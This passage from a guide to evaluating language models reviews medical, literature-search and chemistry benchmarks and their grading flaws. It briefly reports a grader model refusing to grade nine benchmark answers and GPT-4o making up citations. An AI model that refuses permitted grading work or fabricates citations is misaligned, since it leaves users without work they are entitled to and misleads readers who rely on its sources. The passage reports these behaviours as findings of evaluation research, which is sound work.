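Their grading was also much more generous. A model first matched each free answer to the closest of the original four options, or to none if none fitted. A second model then assessed whether the unmatched answers were medically correct. "Review his blood-pressure tablets" would probably count as correct in the cough question because it is closer to the losartan option than to an antibiotic, a scan or an inhaler, though a doctor might reasonably want a more definite answer. People who checked 300 of the matches agreed with 95.5% of them, but a medical expert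 found only about 81% of 200 assessments by the second model fully correct.

Without the options, GPT-OSS 120B scored about 4 points lower under generous grading and 27 points lower under strict grading with unscreened questions. The true effect is probably somewhere between. *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) paired multiple-choice medical questions with free-response versions. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored 39 points lower on average on the free-response versions, but these are much older models.

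In a smaller JMIRx Med study, *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) tested the models on 162 scenarios from the professional medicine part of MMLU-Pro, and physicians graded the answers. Gemini 3 Pro answered 147 correctly (90.7%) with the answer options and 144 (88.9%) without them. DeepSeek R1 dropped from 140 (86.4%) to 131 (80.9%). Neither drop was statistically significant.

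The sample of 162 scenarios is small but large enough to rule out a fall like the one in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study. Gemini got 11 scenarios right only with the options and 8 right only without them, so the 95% range for the change in accuracy when the options are removed runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. The smallest fall among Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models was 24 points.

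Several features of the study could explain the difference:

- The questions had up to ten options, so guessing and elimination added less to the multiple-choice score.
- The researchers reached both models through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and asked them to cite literature. Gemini's open answers had an average of 22.5 references each, so this was probably not a closed-book test.
- The open prompt asked for a diagnosis and a list of alternative diagnoses, which encouraged the model to consider several possibilities, much as a set of options does.
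- Physicians did the grading and accepted clear synonyms of the key.

Bajwa and colleagues also reviewed Gemini's 18 wrong open answers and judged 17 of them clinically reasonable. Some reflected newer guidelines or an equally good treatment. If that judgement is right, most of Gemini's apparent errors were disagreements with the answer key. But only one physician graded the open answers for most scenarios, and the reviewers knew which model they were judging, so another group might have been less generous. Nananukul and Kejriwal could test this explanation by asking physicians to review a few hundred of the answers their grader rejected.

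### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

Another way to stop a model from recognising the correct option is to remove it and keep the distractors. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In the cough question, the model would have to reject the antibiotic, the scan and the inhaler without seeing losartan.

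Six models answered the 68 questions in both forms, with instructions to reason step by step. All of them did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both trained to reason at length, lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B lost the most, falling 38 points to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the paper's text and table don't match on which of them lost how much.

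Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the medicine would do equally well on both versions, so the drops in score suggest that models match familiar patterns. But the new option also changes the task. Exams usually ask for the best available answer, and a candidate who follows that convention may pick the least bad distractor. To choose "none" with confidence, the model has to be sure that all three remaining options are wrong, which can take more knowledge than spotting the right one. The clinician who checked the 100 altered questions rejected 32 of them, which shows how often this matters. No people took the altered test, so nobody knows how much physicians' scores would have dropped. The estimates are also rough because the test had only 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1's drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points.

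Later models also scored lower when Cocchieri and colleagues made the same substitution. GPT-5-mini fell from 90.6% to 64.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 88.9% to 55.2%, and GPT-OSS 120B from 87.1% to 63.5%. The researchers do not mention having a clinician check the altered questions, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been defensible.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, repeated the test with 17 models. Their hardest questions came from case reports in specialist medical journals that end by asking what the reader would do next. When Guo and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the Above" and kept three distractors, GPT-5.2 chose "none" about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised the average by only 2.4 points on these cases. A real patient may have several reasonable next steps, so a clinician's check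 matters even more here than for MedQA, but they do not report one.

The most useful result comes from changing only the wording of the fourth option. GPT-5.2 chose it about 25% of the time when it read "I don't know" instead of "None of the Above", and about 20% of the time when it read "I need assistance". The cases were the same and the distractors just as wrong in all three versions, so questions with weak keys cannot explain these differences. How often a model rejects bad options therefore depends heavily on how a test phrases the alternative. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown how far those models have improved.

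### Exam technique without medical knowledge

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested how well a model can do on questions whose answers it could not have learned. A physician invented an organ, the Glianorex, and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and then wrote exam questions from it, 488 in total, with French translations.

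The models averaged 63.8% on questions about an organ that does not exist, without having seen the textbooks that describe it. Two physicians, who had not seen the textbooks either, answered 100 of the English questions and scored 27% each, about what blind guessing would earn. Correcting for guessing lowers the models' average to 52%, which would mean they knew about half the facts. Since they lacked that knowledge, they were clearly not guessing blindly.

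To see how, Griot and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 explain its choices. Sometimes it applied knowledge of real autoimmune diseases to the invented one, and sometimes it made up facts about the organ. It also openly used exam technique, for instance preferring a highly specific option on the grounds that such options are often correct when the others are generic. It scored 70.1% with the full question and 46.5% with only the options, so the question text and the options each helped a good deal.

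These figures probably exaggerate how much exam technique helps on a real exam. Language models wrote both the correct and incorrect options, and they may write correct ones in a style that other models recognise. The options DeepSeek-V3 picked were not significantly longer or shorter than the rest, so length alone does not explain its choices. A fairer test would use questions written by human examiners about medical findings published after the models were trained.

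Options-only tests on existing exams come closer to this, because people wrote most of the questions. Cocchieri and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B the options without the questions. The models chose the correct answer 39% to 44% of the time on MedQA, 37% to 41% on MedMCQA and 48% to 52% on the medical parts of MMLU, compared with 25% by chance. They may have used clues in the wording, but they may also have inferred the missing question, as in BenchMarker's test, or remembered it from training.

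One simple clue is that some answers are correct more often than others. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) measures this with a program that never reads the question and picks whichever option was most often correct in the training questions. It scores 28.1% on 3,842 test questions, only about 3 points above chance. The paper also describes a control in which each question appears with the options of a different question. A model that uses the question should fall to chance on this control. If it stays well above chance, something in the options reveals the answers.

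A model that scores 44% when shown only the answer options would also know many of the answers it got right if it saw the questions, so clues don't necessarily account for 44 points of its ordinary score. The options-only score is most useful for comparing two versions of a test, since better distractors should bring it closer to chance.

### Choosing a format

Multiple choice is adequate when the work is a choice from a fixed list, such as assigning a patient to one of five levels of urgency, choosing a billing code, or deciding whether someone meets the entry rules for a trial. It also works for sorting strong models from weak ones before a more expensive test. A low score is usually a bad sign, but the builder should first check that the format alone isn't the cause, because some small models in Cocchieri and colleagues' study did better when they could answer freely.

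Multiple choice is a reasonable first test in safety assessments, where overstating a model's ability is a less serious error than understating it. If a model cannot pick the right answer to a question about a dangerous pathogen from four options, it is unlikely to produce that answer without them.

Multiple-choice scores are misleading when users will not supply the options. As Cocchieri and colleagues point out, physicians have to reach their conclusions without a list of options. A good multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a tool can suggest correct diagnoses from a patient's description or detect when every proposed treatment is wrong. It is also a poor basis for choosing between a small medical model and a large general one, because their ranking can change when the options are removed.

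Some formats fall between multiple choice and open answers. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) prompts models for the text of the answer instead of its letter, and on some questions for every correct statement in a list. There are 31 ways to select one or more of five statements, so a blind guess succeeds only about 3% of the time. Adding well-designed distractors also makes guessing harder. A program can still grade the answers, but the model does not have to come up with them itself.

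A benchmark builder who chooses open answers should remove questions that can't be answered without their options and reword the rest to say what kind of answer is wanted. For the cough question, "What is the best next step?" allows several good answers, but "Which of his medicines would you change?" gives away most of the solution. It is often better to keep the broad question and have clinicians list every acceptable answer in advance, including "stop lisinopril" and a switch to any drug in losartan's class. The model should have the same reasoning settings in both formats, or the difference in scores will reflect the settings as well as the format.

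A trial on 200 questions will show whether the conversion to open answers has worked. The builder runs the model on both formats and gives a clinician every open answer that was marked wrong where the model had picked the right option. The clinician doesn't see the grader's verdict. If accuracy falls as much as it did in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the clinician will have at least 60 answers to read. If most of them are medically sound, the builder should fix the list of accepted answers before publishing a score.

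## Testing whether a model can find and read the literature

Researchers use "literature task" to describe several kinds of work that need different skills. In an invented trial, doctors switched 62 patients with a cough from lisinopril to losartan. The abstract reports that most of the coughs went away. The results section adds that four patients stopped taking losartan because of dizziness, a figure charts the coughing week by week, and a supplementary spreadsheet lists the results for patients over 75. Nobody stayed on lisinopril for comparison, so some of the coughs might have gone away without the switch.

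A model that is given this abstract only has to read a short text to judge whether the switch helped. To report how many patients became dizzy, it must find the trial among millions of papers and then locate one number in it. A doctor deciding whether to rely on the trial also needs to know that it had no comparison group and how its result fits with other studies. A model may do some of these tasks well and others badly, so a single "literature" score means little unless the reader knows which skills it covers.

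### Judging a supplied abstract

PubMedQA tests only whether a model can judge an abstract it is given. Jin and colleagues used PubMed, a search engine for biomedical papers, to find about 760,000 articles with questions as titles. About 120,000 of these had abstracts with a labelled conclusion that the researchers could remove.

Two medical-degree candidates then labelled 1,000 of the questions yes, no or maybe. One read the conclusion, which usually states the answer, while the other read only the rest of the abstract, which is the text a model is given. They discussed any question they labelled differently and dropped it if they could not agree. The final labels are 55.2% yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe, and 500 of the questions form the test set.

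Jin and colleagues estimate that as few as 1% of the labels may be wrong, because an error remains only if both annotators make the same mistake. That holds if their mistakes are independent, but two people can easily misread a hedged conclusion in the same way.

The questions also need less numerical reasoning than they seem to. Jin and colleagues sampled 200 and found that 96.5% involved numbers, but most of the abstracts for those questions also described the numbers in words, such as "significantly lower". Only 21% gave the numbers alone.

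The answer key records each paper's own conclusion. For the question about statins before heart bypass surgery, the abstract describes 221 patients at one hospital and the key is "yes". A model that answered "maybe" because one hospital's records can't settle the question would be marked wrong, though a cautious doctor might agree with it.

Some researchers now turn PubMedQA into a search test by withholding the abstract. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), which describes a system that searches for evidence before answering medical questions, uses 500 questions this way. A program that always answers yes would still score about 55%, so withholding the abstract doesn't quite force the model to retrieve evidence, although the paper says it does. A model that does search may also find a larger study with the opposite result, but its answer will still be graded against a key based on the original abstract. Anyone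 using this version should record which papers the model relied on.

### Questions that only one paper can answer

LitQA2, the literature part of LAB-Bench, requires the model to find the paper. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how experts wrote LitQA2's 248 multiple-choice questions. Each answer had to appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. The experts therefore chose obscure intermediate findings from very recent papers, then removed any question that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source. In the invented trial, the number of patients who became dizzy could be an answer, but the improvement in coughing could not, because the abstract reports it.

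Under these rules, a model can't succeed by reading abstracts alone, and it is unlikely to have learned an obscure finding from a paper published after its training. Because each question has a single source, the grader can also match DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) to check whether the model cited the paper the question writer used. Skarlinski and colleagues call the share of questions for which the model cites the right paper "recall". If a model cites the right paper but gives the wrong answer, it found the source but failed to read it correctly.

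Such questions age quickly. A later review may repeat the finding, and new models train on papers that were recent in 2024. A builder can rerun the questions closed-book each year and drop those that models answer from memory. The rules also favour minor details, because other papers soon repeat an important result. A high LitQA2 score therefore shows that a model can find a detail, which is only part of what a researcher wants from a literature search.

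The builder also has to decide what the model may search. *Aviary* (2024), a follow-up to this work, used a local collection for each group of questions that held over a hundred times as many papers as questions. A fixed collection gives every model the same papers and doesn't change between tests, but searching it is much easier than searching the whole literature. *Aviary* also kept 49 of the 248 questions as a held-out test set, while the other 199 were public.

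### Accuracy and precision

LitQA2 includes an option to decline, worded "Insufficient information to answer this question". This makes two scores possible:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

precision = correct answers ÷ questions answered

Skarlinski and colleagues compared the accuracy and precision of human researchers with those of PaperQA2, a program built around a language model. PaperQA2 searches for papers, ranks and summarises the relevant passages, and writes an answer from the best ones. It can search again if it has found too little, or follow the citations to and from a useful paper. PaperQA2 had an accuracy of 66.0% and a precision of 85.2%, compared with 67.7% and 73.8% for the human researchers.

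Dividing accuracy by precision gives the share of questions answered, which is about 78% for PaperQA2 and 92% for the researchers. Out of 100 questions, the results look roughly like this:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Human researchers | 68 | 24 | 8 |

PaperQA2 and the researchers gave about the same number of correct answers, but the researchers gave twice as many wrong ones. Which result is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and declining earns nothing. PaperQA2 then scores 66 − 12*c* and the researchers 68 − 24*c*, so PaperQA2 is ahead whenever *c* is more than about one sixth. Someone checking a drug dose would set *c* far higher than that, while someone collecting leads to follow up by hand might set it close to zero.

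Precision alone is misleading, since a system could score 100% by answering only its ten safest questions. A benchmark that lets systems decline questions should report accuracy, precision and the share declined.

### PaperQA2 against human researchers

The nine people in this comparison had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science. They had about a week and could use any online tool and anything their institutions subscribed to. PaperQA2's precision was significantly higher than theirs, but its accuracy was not significantly different. Skarlinski and colleagues had used LitQA2 to develop PaperQA2, which could have inflated its score, so they wrote another 101 questions after most of the engineering was finished. PaperQA2 did about as well on these as on the original 147.

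The payments make the difference in precision harder to interpret. The researchers earned $3 to $12 per question, depending on performance, and were told to get as many right as possible, so they had a reason to guess when they were unsure. If wrong answers had cost them money, they would probably have declined more often and been more precise. The result is good evidence that a 2024 system could match trained people at finding details, but weaker evidence that it was better at declining to answer when it had failed to find them.

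Skarlinski and colleagues also tested PaperQA2 with different components. Better software for extracting text from papers made no significant difference to LitQA2 scores, probably because each question usually depends on a single passage. But they found good extraction crucial when they used PaperQA2 to take data from tables, so a system that scrambles tables could still do well on LitQA2.

### What LABBench2 changed

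Laurent and colleagues addressed some of these gaps in LABBench2, which has 1,912 tasks. Of these, 414 concern DNA and protein sequences or molecular cloning, and 125 concern faulty laboratory protocols. The other 1,373 require documents or databases, but they include three versions of each of 201 questions about figures and tables.

LitQA3 replaces LitQA2 with 168 open-response questions, most of them new. People with doctorates or in doctoral programmes wrote the questions, and each one went through several rounds of review. Reviewers checked that the answer was correct and in the source, that no other source could supply or contradict it, and that the question gave enough information to identify the paper. "How many patients stopped treatment because of dizziness?" would fail the last check, because many trials report such a number. If the trial switched patients from lisinopril to losartan,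 the question would have to say so and perhaps give the size of the trial.

Models' accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to open responses and more realistic tasks. They changed the questions, the answer format and the supplied material at once, so the results don't separate the effects of these changes. Removing the multiple-choice options may alone account for a good part of the drop, since it lowered some scores on medical exam questions substantially.

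The table below shows the best score for each kind of document or database task on Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard in August 2026. For questions about figures and tables, the scores are from the version in which the model has to find the paper itself.

| Task set | Questions | What the model must do | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrialQA | 120 | Find a clinical trial and extract a fact | 93.3 |
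| PatentQA | 121 | Find a patent and extract a fact | 90.9 |
| SourceQualQA | 150 | Explain why experts excluded a study | 90.0 |
| LitQA3 | 168 | Find a paper and answer from its full text | 85.1 |
| TableQA2 | 100 | Find a paper and read one of its tables | 70.0 |
| DbQA2 | 86 | Find a record in a scientific database | 45.3 |
| FigQA2 | 101 | Find a paper and read one of its figures | 42.6 |
| SuppQA2 | 125 | Find a fact in a paper's supplementary files | 36.8 |

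GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro lead here, but newer models do much better overall. The best average on the August leaderboard was 60.9%, for GPT-5.2 with tools. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reproduces a table that Google published in September, with LABBench2 scores of 86.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 84.2% for Claude Opus 5.

Zeeb does not break the new scores down by task or describe the tools the models had. But the leaderboard has 15 sets of tasks, and if the best scores on databases, supplements and unaided figure questions had not changed, a model would need to average about 97% on the other twelve to reach 86.2% overall. So if Google ran the whole benchmark and weighted the sets equally, models have almost certainly improved on at least some of these weak areas. A laboratory that depends on one of them should ask for its separate score.

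Grading can also affect the result. In June 2026, Generality Labs reran parts of the benchmark by Laurent and colleagues on GPT-5.2, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the answers. GPT-5.2 scored 79.9% on LitQA3 with tools, close to the 81.5% in the original paper. But Claude refused to grade nine of the 168 answers, and Generality Labs left these out of the score. Counting them as wrong would lower it to about 76%.

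### Separating finding from reading

When LABBench2 launched, Laurent and colleagues said they wanted to be able to tell when retrieval limited a model. Its questions about figures and tables, for example, come in several versions. In the easiest, the model receives an image of the figure. In another, it receives the whole paper and must locate the figure. In the hardest, it receives only the question and must find the paper too. For the invented trial, the question might be "In which week did the share of patients still coughing fall below half?"

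GPT-5.2 had the best score on the August leaderboard in all three versions of the figure questions: 66.3% with the image, 64.4% with the paper and 42.6% with neither. Out of 101 questions, that is 67, 65 and 43 correct answers. Its 58 failures in the hardest version therefore divide up as follows:

- Reading the figure: 101 − 67 = 34
- Locating the figure in the paper: 67 − 65 = 2
- Finding the paper: 65 − 43 = 22

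Most of the failures seem to come from reading. However, this subtraction assigns a question to reading whenever the model gets it wrong with the image in front of it, even if the model would not have found the paper either. Another way to estimate the search failures is to treat success as a product:

share correct with nothing given = share of papers found × share correct with the paper given

0.426 = *f* × 0.644, so *f* = 0.66

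On this estimate, GPT-5.2 found about two-thirds of the papers. Perfect search would raise its score from 42.6% to 64.4%, and perfect reading with the same search would raise it to about 66%, so fixing either one would help about equally.

Both calculations are approximate. The product assumes that the papers the model found were as easy to read as the ones it missed, and that the model never answered correctly without the paper. Tools also affect scores, so a fair comparison needs the same tools in all three versions. In the original paper, GPT-5.2 scored only 56.4% on the image version without tools.

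Part of the difficulty attributed to finding papers may come from missing figures. GPT-5.2 answered about 80% of LitQA3 questions, which it could hardly have done without finding the right papers. But its search tool may often return a paper's text without the figures needed to answer a question. To check this, the builder can record which paper the model cites and whether it opened the figure, then compare the three versions question by question.

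Tables are easier, and reading one that is already in view is close to a solved problem. The best scores were 95.0% with an image of the table, 88.0% with the paper and 70.0% with neither. Each score came from a different model, so the differences between them don't show how much any single model's score changes.

### Supplements and databases

Researchers often put methods, full results and raw data in supplementary files. The best score on questions about these files was 36.8%, less than half the best LitQA3 score, although both sets of questions require the model to find a paper. Laurent and colleagues suspect that the variety of formats causes the difficulty, since supplements can be PDFs, spreadsheets, plain data files or images. If a model compiling results for a review missed the supplement in the invented trial, it could report the overall improvement but not that the improvement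 was smaller in patients over 75.

To choose databases for DbQA2, Laurent and colleagues had a language model read 1,000 recent papers on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before journal publication, and note where the data came from or were deposited. They took the most common databases and added others that their scientists recommended, for a total of 43. This is a good way to achieve content validity because the selection reflects what biologists use. However, the 86 questions average only two per database, so a laboratory that relies on one database has to write its own questions about it.

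GPT-5.2 got 7.0% of the database questions right without tools, so models can answer few of them from memory. Even with tools, the best model answered fewer than half correctly. A model has to choose the right database, work out how its records are organised and tell apart entries with similar names. Questions about patents and clinical trials were much easier, with best scores above 90%, even though some also require reading a table or figure. These two sets leave little room to distinguish between strong models.

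### Judging whether a study is sound

In a systematic review, reviewers collect all the studies on a narrow question and use explicit criteria to decide which to include. Laurent and colleagues built SourceQualQA from studies excluded from 100 freely available systematic reviews. For each item, the model receives the review's research question and the DOI of an excluded study, and must explain why the reviewers left it out. The invented trial might be excluded from a review of losartan because it had no comparison group. Even a sound trial might be excluded if it enrolled children and the review was about adults.

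Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.0% on this task, but the question already reveals that experts rejected the study. The model only has to find a plausible fault, so one that finds fault with every study would do well. Reviewers also have the harder job of deciding which studies to reject. Builders could test this by mixing in studies accepted for the same reviews and asking the model for a decision as well as a reason. They should also block access to the reviews, because a model with web search could look up the experts' explanation.

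### Combining papers and checking the citations

Each LitQA3 question has one source, but someone writing a review has to combine dozens. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScholarQABench to test this kind of synthesis. The benchmark has 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine, and 208 long answers written by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who spent about an hour on each. Its measures include correctness, coverage, organisation and citation accuracy.

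Asai and colleagues also built OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, generates feedback on the draft and searches again to fill the gaps. Sixteen scientists compared its answers with 108 of the expert-written ones. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o and 51% when it ran on a much smaller model. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without the search system only about 31% of the time. The scientists valued OpenScholar's answers partly for including more information, which an expert with one hour can't easily match. Broader coverage helps readers, but it doesn't mean the answers are correct more often.

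Citations were the clearest weakness of models without search. In 2024, Asai and colleagues reported that GPT-4o made up citations in 78% to 90% of cases when asked for recent literature. A program can detect made-up citations by looking up each paper, but it is harder to detect when a real paper does not support the sentence citing it. For example, a model might write that losartan rarely causes a cough and cite a real trial that measured only blood pressure.

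To look for this second fault, Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to write 240 encyclopedia articles about human genes and compared them with Wikipedia's articles on the same genes. Experts graded a sample of statements without knowing where each came from. Among PaperQA2's valid statements, 83.0% had a citation that supported them, 13.5% had one that did not, and 3.5% had none. The figures for Wikipedia were 61.5%, 24.9% and 13.6%. Of PaperQA2's 23 unsupported statements, 12 contradicted their sources or overstated them, which may mislead readers who never open the source. Another ten were probably correct but had a wrong or overly broad citation, which a reader can repair.

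*MedCite* (2025) describes a system that answers medical questions with citations readers can verify. Its developers tested it on 500 questions from PubMedQA and 618 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a set written by biomedical experts, after removing the supporting documents from both. The answer keys show whether the final yes or no is correct, but not whether the citations support it. A model can correctly answer "yes" and cite a paper that found the opposite. A builder therefore needs a separate citation score, for which someone checks each statement against the passage it cites. For clinical use, statements about doses, side effects and who should avoid a drug should be scored separately, because a good average could hide errors in them.

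### Missing answers, conflicting studies and when to stop

Most literature benchmarks reward a model for finding an answer that the benchmark's builder knows exists. Real searches often find nothing because nobody has done the study. Skarlinski and colleagues intended some LitQA2 questions to be unanswerable, but their headline scores do not separate these from the rest. LABBench2's published scores are accuracies, so a model gets no more credit for saying it cannot find the answer than for guessing wrong.

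Skarlinski and colleagues tried a more direct test. They wrote 42 statements in their own fields that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported on, and gave them to a version of PaperQA2 that looks for contradictions in the literature. It chose "lack of evidence" for 98% of them, but a system that chooses this response too readily would also do well. On another test, where half the statements were true and half were false, the system was right on 73% with a false-alarm rate of 7%, which means it caught only about 53% of the false statements. A fair test needs both statements that the literature addresses and statements that it doesn't, so that a system can't get full marks by choosing "lack of evidence" too readily.

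A larger gap is the lack of testing on conflicting studies. LitQA3's question writers had to avoid answers that another source contradicts, which makes grading reliable but excludes the disagreements that researchers spend much of their time on. In 93 biology papers, the contradiction-finding system flagged an average of 2.34 claims per paper. One paper linked high levels of a protein called LEF1 to longer survival in bowel cancer, while a study the following year linked them to shorter survival.

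Experts who saw the system's reasoning agreed with 70% of the contradictions they checked. Other experts judged a mixture of flagged and unflagged claims from the same passages without seeing the reasoning. They agreed with the system about 60% of the time and with one another about 76% of the time. The 60% figure is the better guide to the system's reliability, because a confident explanation can sway a reviewer. A correct flag shows only that two papers disagree. To weigh the LEF1 studies, a model would have to compare their patients, methods and sample sizes, and perhaps conclude that the question is still open.

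According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench*, current benchmarks do not fully capture abilities such as reconciling conflicting results and interpreting incomplete evidence. OpenAI had an interest in saying this because it was launching a rival benchmark, but LitQA3's rules support the claim. *LifeSciBench* describes LAB-Bench and LABBench2 as the existing benchmarks closest to it in spirit.

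Single-source questions also make it hard to test whether a model knows when to stop searching, because the search can end as soon as the model finds the paper. PaperQA2's most accurate runs averaged 1.26 searches per question. For a review of side effects, the model should continue until reading more papers no longer changes the answer. A builder can measure this by running the same questions with limits of, say, 10, 40 and 160 papers. If the answers still change between 40 and 160, a model that stopped at 40 stopped too early.

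With a fixed collection, the benchmark's builder can also test whether a model declines to answer when the answer is missing. The builder runs each question twice, once with the source paper in the collection and once after removing it. In the second run, the model should decline unless it can find the fact elsewhere. If it answers correctly, it probably remembers the fact from training or the question has a second source, and the builder should replace the question. If it gives a confident wrong answer, it may do the same when a user asks about something nobody has studied.

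## Grading chemistry and DNA answers by computation

A question that asks for a molecule that dissolves better in water may have thousands of correct answers, too many to list in an answer key. But a computer can work out many properties of a molecule or a DNA sequence from its written form, so a benchmark builder can write a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer meets the requirements. Open-response questions can then be graded without a person or a second model.

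### Molecules written as text

SMILES (simplified molecular input line-entry system) is the most common way to write a molecule as text. Each letter stands for an atom, and neighbouring letters are bonded. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is written CCO because it has a carbon bonded to a second carbon, which is bonded to an oxygen. Writers usually leave out the hydrogen atoms because a program can work out how many are attached to each atom.

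The writer can start anywhere in the molecule, so OCC is also ethanol, as is C(O)C, where the brackets mark a side branch. If the key is CCO, a program that compares answers letter by letter would reject both. COC has the same letters as CCO but is a different substance, dimethyl ether, which is a gas at room temperature. Partial credit for similar text would therefore add another error by rewarding COC. *ChemLLM* (2024) warns that common text-overlap scores can favour an answer with the expected style even when its facts are wrong.

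The same molecule can be spelled as different SMILES strings, so a verifier rebuilds the molecule from the string and writes it out again by fixed rules. The result, the canonical SMILES, is the same for every spelling. *MolLangData* (Cai, He and colleagues, 2026) used a version that also records electric charge, isotopes and the arrangement of atoms in space, so two mirror-image molecules count as different answers.

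### One question with several right answers

Suppose a model must write a molecule with the formula C3H8O that contains an alcohol group. The verifier reads the string, counts the atoms, including hydrogens the string leaves out, and checks for an oxygen joined to one carbon and one hydrogen.

| Answer | Molecule | Formula | Alcohol group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCCO | Propan-1-ol | C3H8O | Yes | Correct |
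| CC(O)C | Propan-2-ol (rubbing alcohol) | C3H8O | Yes | Correct |
| COCC | Methoxyethane | C3H8O | No | Wrong |
| CCO | Ethanol | C2H6O | Yes | Wrong |
| CC(O | None (the bracket never closes) | – | – | Wrong |

Propan-2-ol has eight hydrogens: three on each end carbon, one on the middle carbon, and one on the oxygen. Propan-1-ol is a different substance with a different canonical SMILES, so a grader using a key that listed only one of them would reject the other.

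The benchmark for ether0, a chemistry model from FutureHouse, includes questions of this type. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) took the formulas from real molecules so that every question would have an answer. A made-up formula might match no molecule. The sample formula in their paper, C3H10O2, has this problem, because a molecule with three carbons and two oxygens can have at most eight hydrogens.

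### ChemBench and its chemists

ChemBench, the best-known comparison of models with chemists, uses mostly exam-style questions. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*. By the time the paper appeared in *Nature Chemistry*, the benchmark had grown to 2,788 question-answer pairs, of which 2,544 are multiple choice and 244 are open-ended. The team wrote or collected 1,039 by hand, partly from university exams, and generated the rest semi-automatically, largely from chemical databases. At least two scientists besides the original curator reviewed each question.

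Nineteen chemists answered ChemBench-Mini, a subset of 236 questions. In a post on Springer Nature Communities, the team says it invited colleagues and built a website that drew the molecules, because most chemists do not find SMILES easy to read. Of the sixteen volunteers who described their experience, thirteen were doctoral students with master's degrees, two were past their first postdoctoral job and one had a bachelor's degree. On part of the test, they could use tools such as web search and the drawing program ChemDraw, but not language models or help from other people. They could not skip questions.

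OpenAI's o1-preview scored nearly twice as high as the best chemist, and many other models beat the chemists' average. But even the strongest models did poorly on some basic tasks. One task was predicting how many signals a molecule gives in a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, which depends on how many distinct groups of hydrogens it has. Ethanol has three such groups, one on each carbon and one on the oxygen. o1-preview got 22% of these questions right. The comparison with the chemists is unequal here because they saw a drawing of the molecule, while the model had to work out its symmetry from a SMILES string.

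Mirza and colleagues also had several models rate their confidence from 1 to 5. On questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 1 for the only question it got right and an average of 4 for the six it got wrong. Seven questions are too few to measure anything precisely, but across the whole test, most of the models' ratings were a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were better on average, but on questions about hazard labels its confidence was almost the same for right answers (2.0) as for wrong ones (1.83). Chemists can't rely on such a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

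Beating these chemists is limited evidence of chemical skill, because the overall score rewards breadth and few chemists know polymers, toxicology and analytical chemistry equally well. A specialist could also outscore the best of the 19 volunteers, most of them students, in the specialist's own subject. Some questions came from the question bank for a German certification exam on restricted chemicals. GPT-4 got 71% of the sampled questions right and the chemists got 3%, probably because the exam tests details of a regulation that few chemists memorise. Yet models scored poorly on chemical safety as a whole, so success on these questions did not carry over even to others on the same topic.

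The models found professional judgement even harder. When asked which of two compounds a drug chemist would rather pursue, they often matched the chemists' choices no better than random guessing would. Mirza and colleagues suggest that the results may reveal more about the limits of the questions than about the models, which seems right. The results are good evidence that models in 2024 knew more textbook chemistry than a typical doctoral student, but weak evidence about anything that depends on working out a molecule's structure.

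ChemBench is also no longer much use for ranking strong models. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* cites a study in which o1 and two settings of o3-mini did equally well on ChemBench-Mini. *ChemLLM* introduced a different benchmark with the same name and 4,100 multiple-choice questions, so it is worth checking which test a "ChemBench score" refers to.

### Tests of molecular structure

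Short-answer questions that a program can grade distinguish models much better than ChemBench, which barely separated models trained to reason at length from those without such training. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* introduced ChemIQ, a set of 816 short-answer questions in organic chemistry. Three models trained to reason at length scored 50% to 57%, while models without that training scored 3% to 7%.

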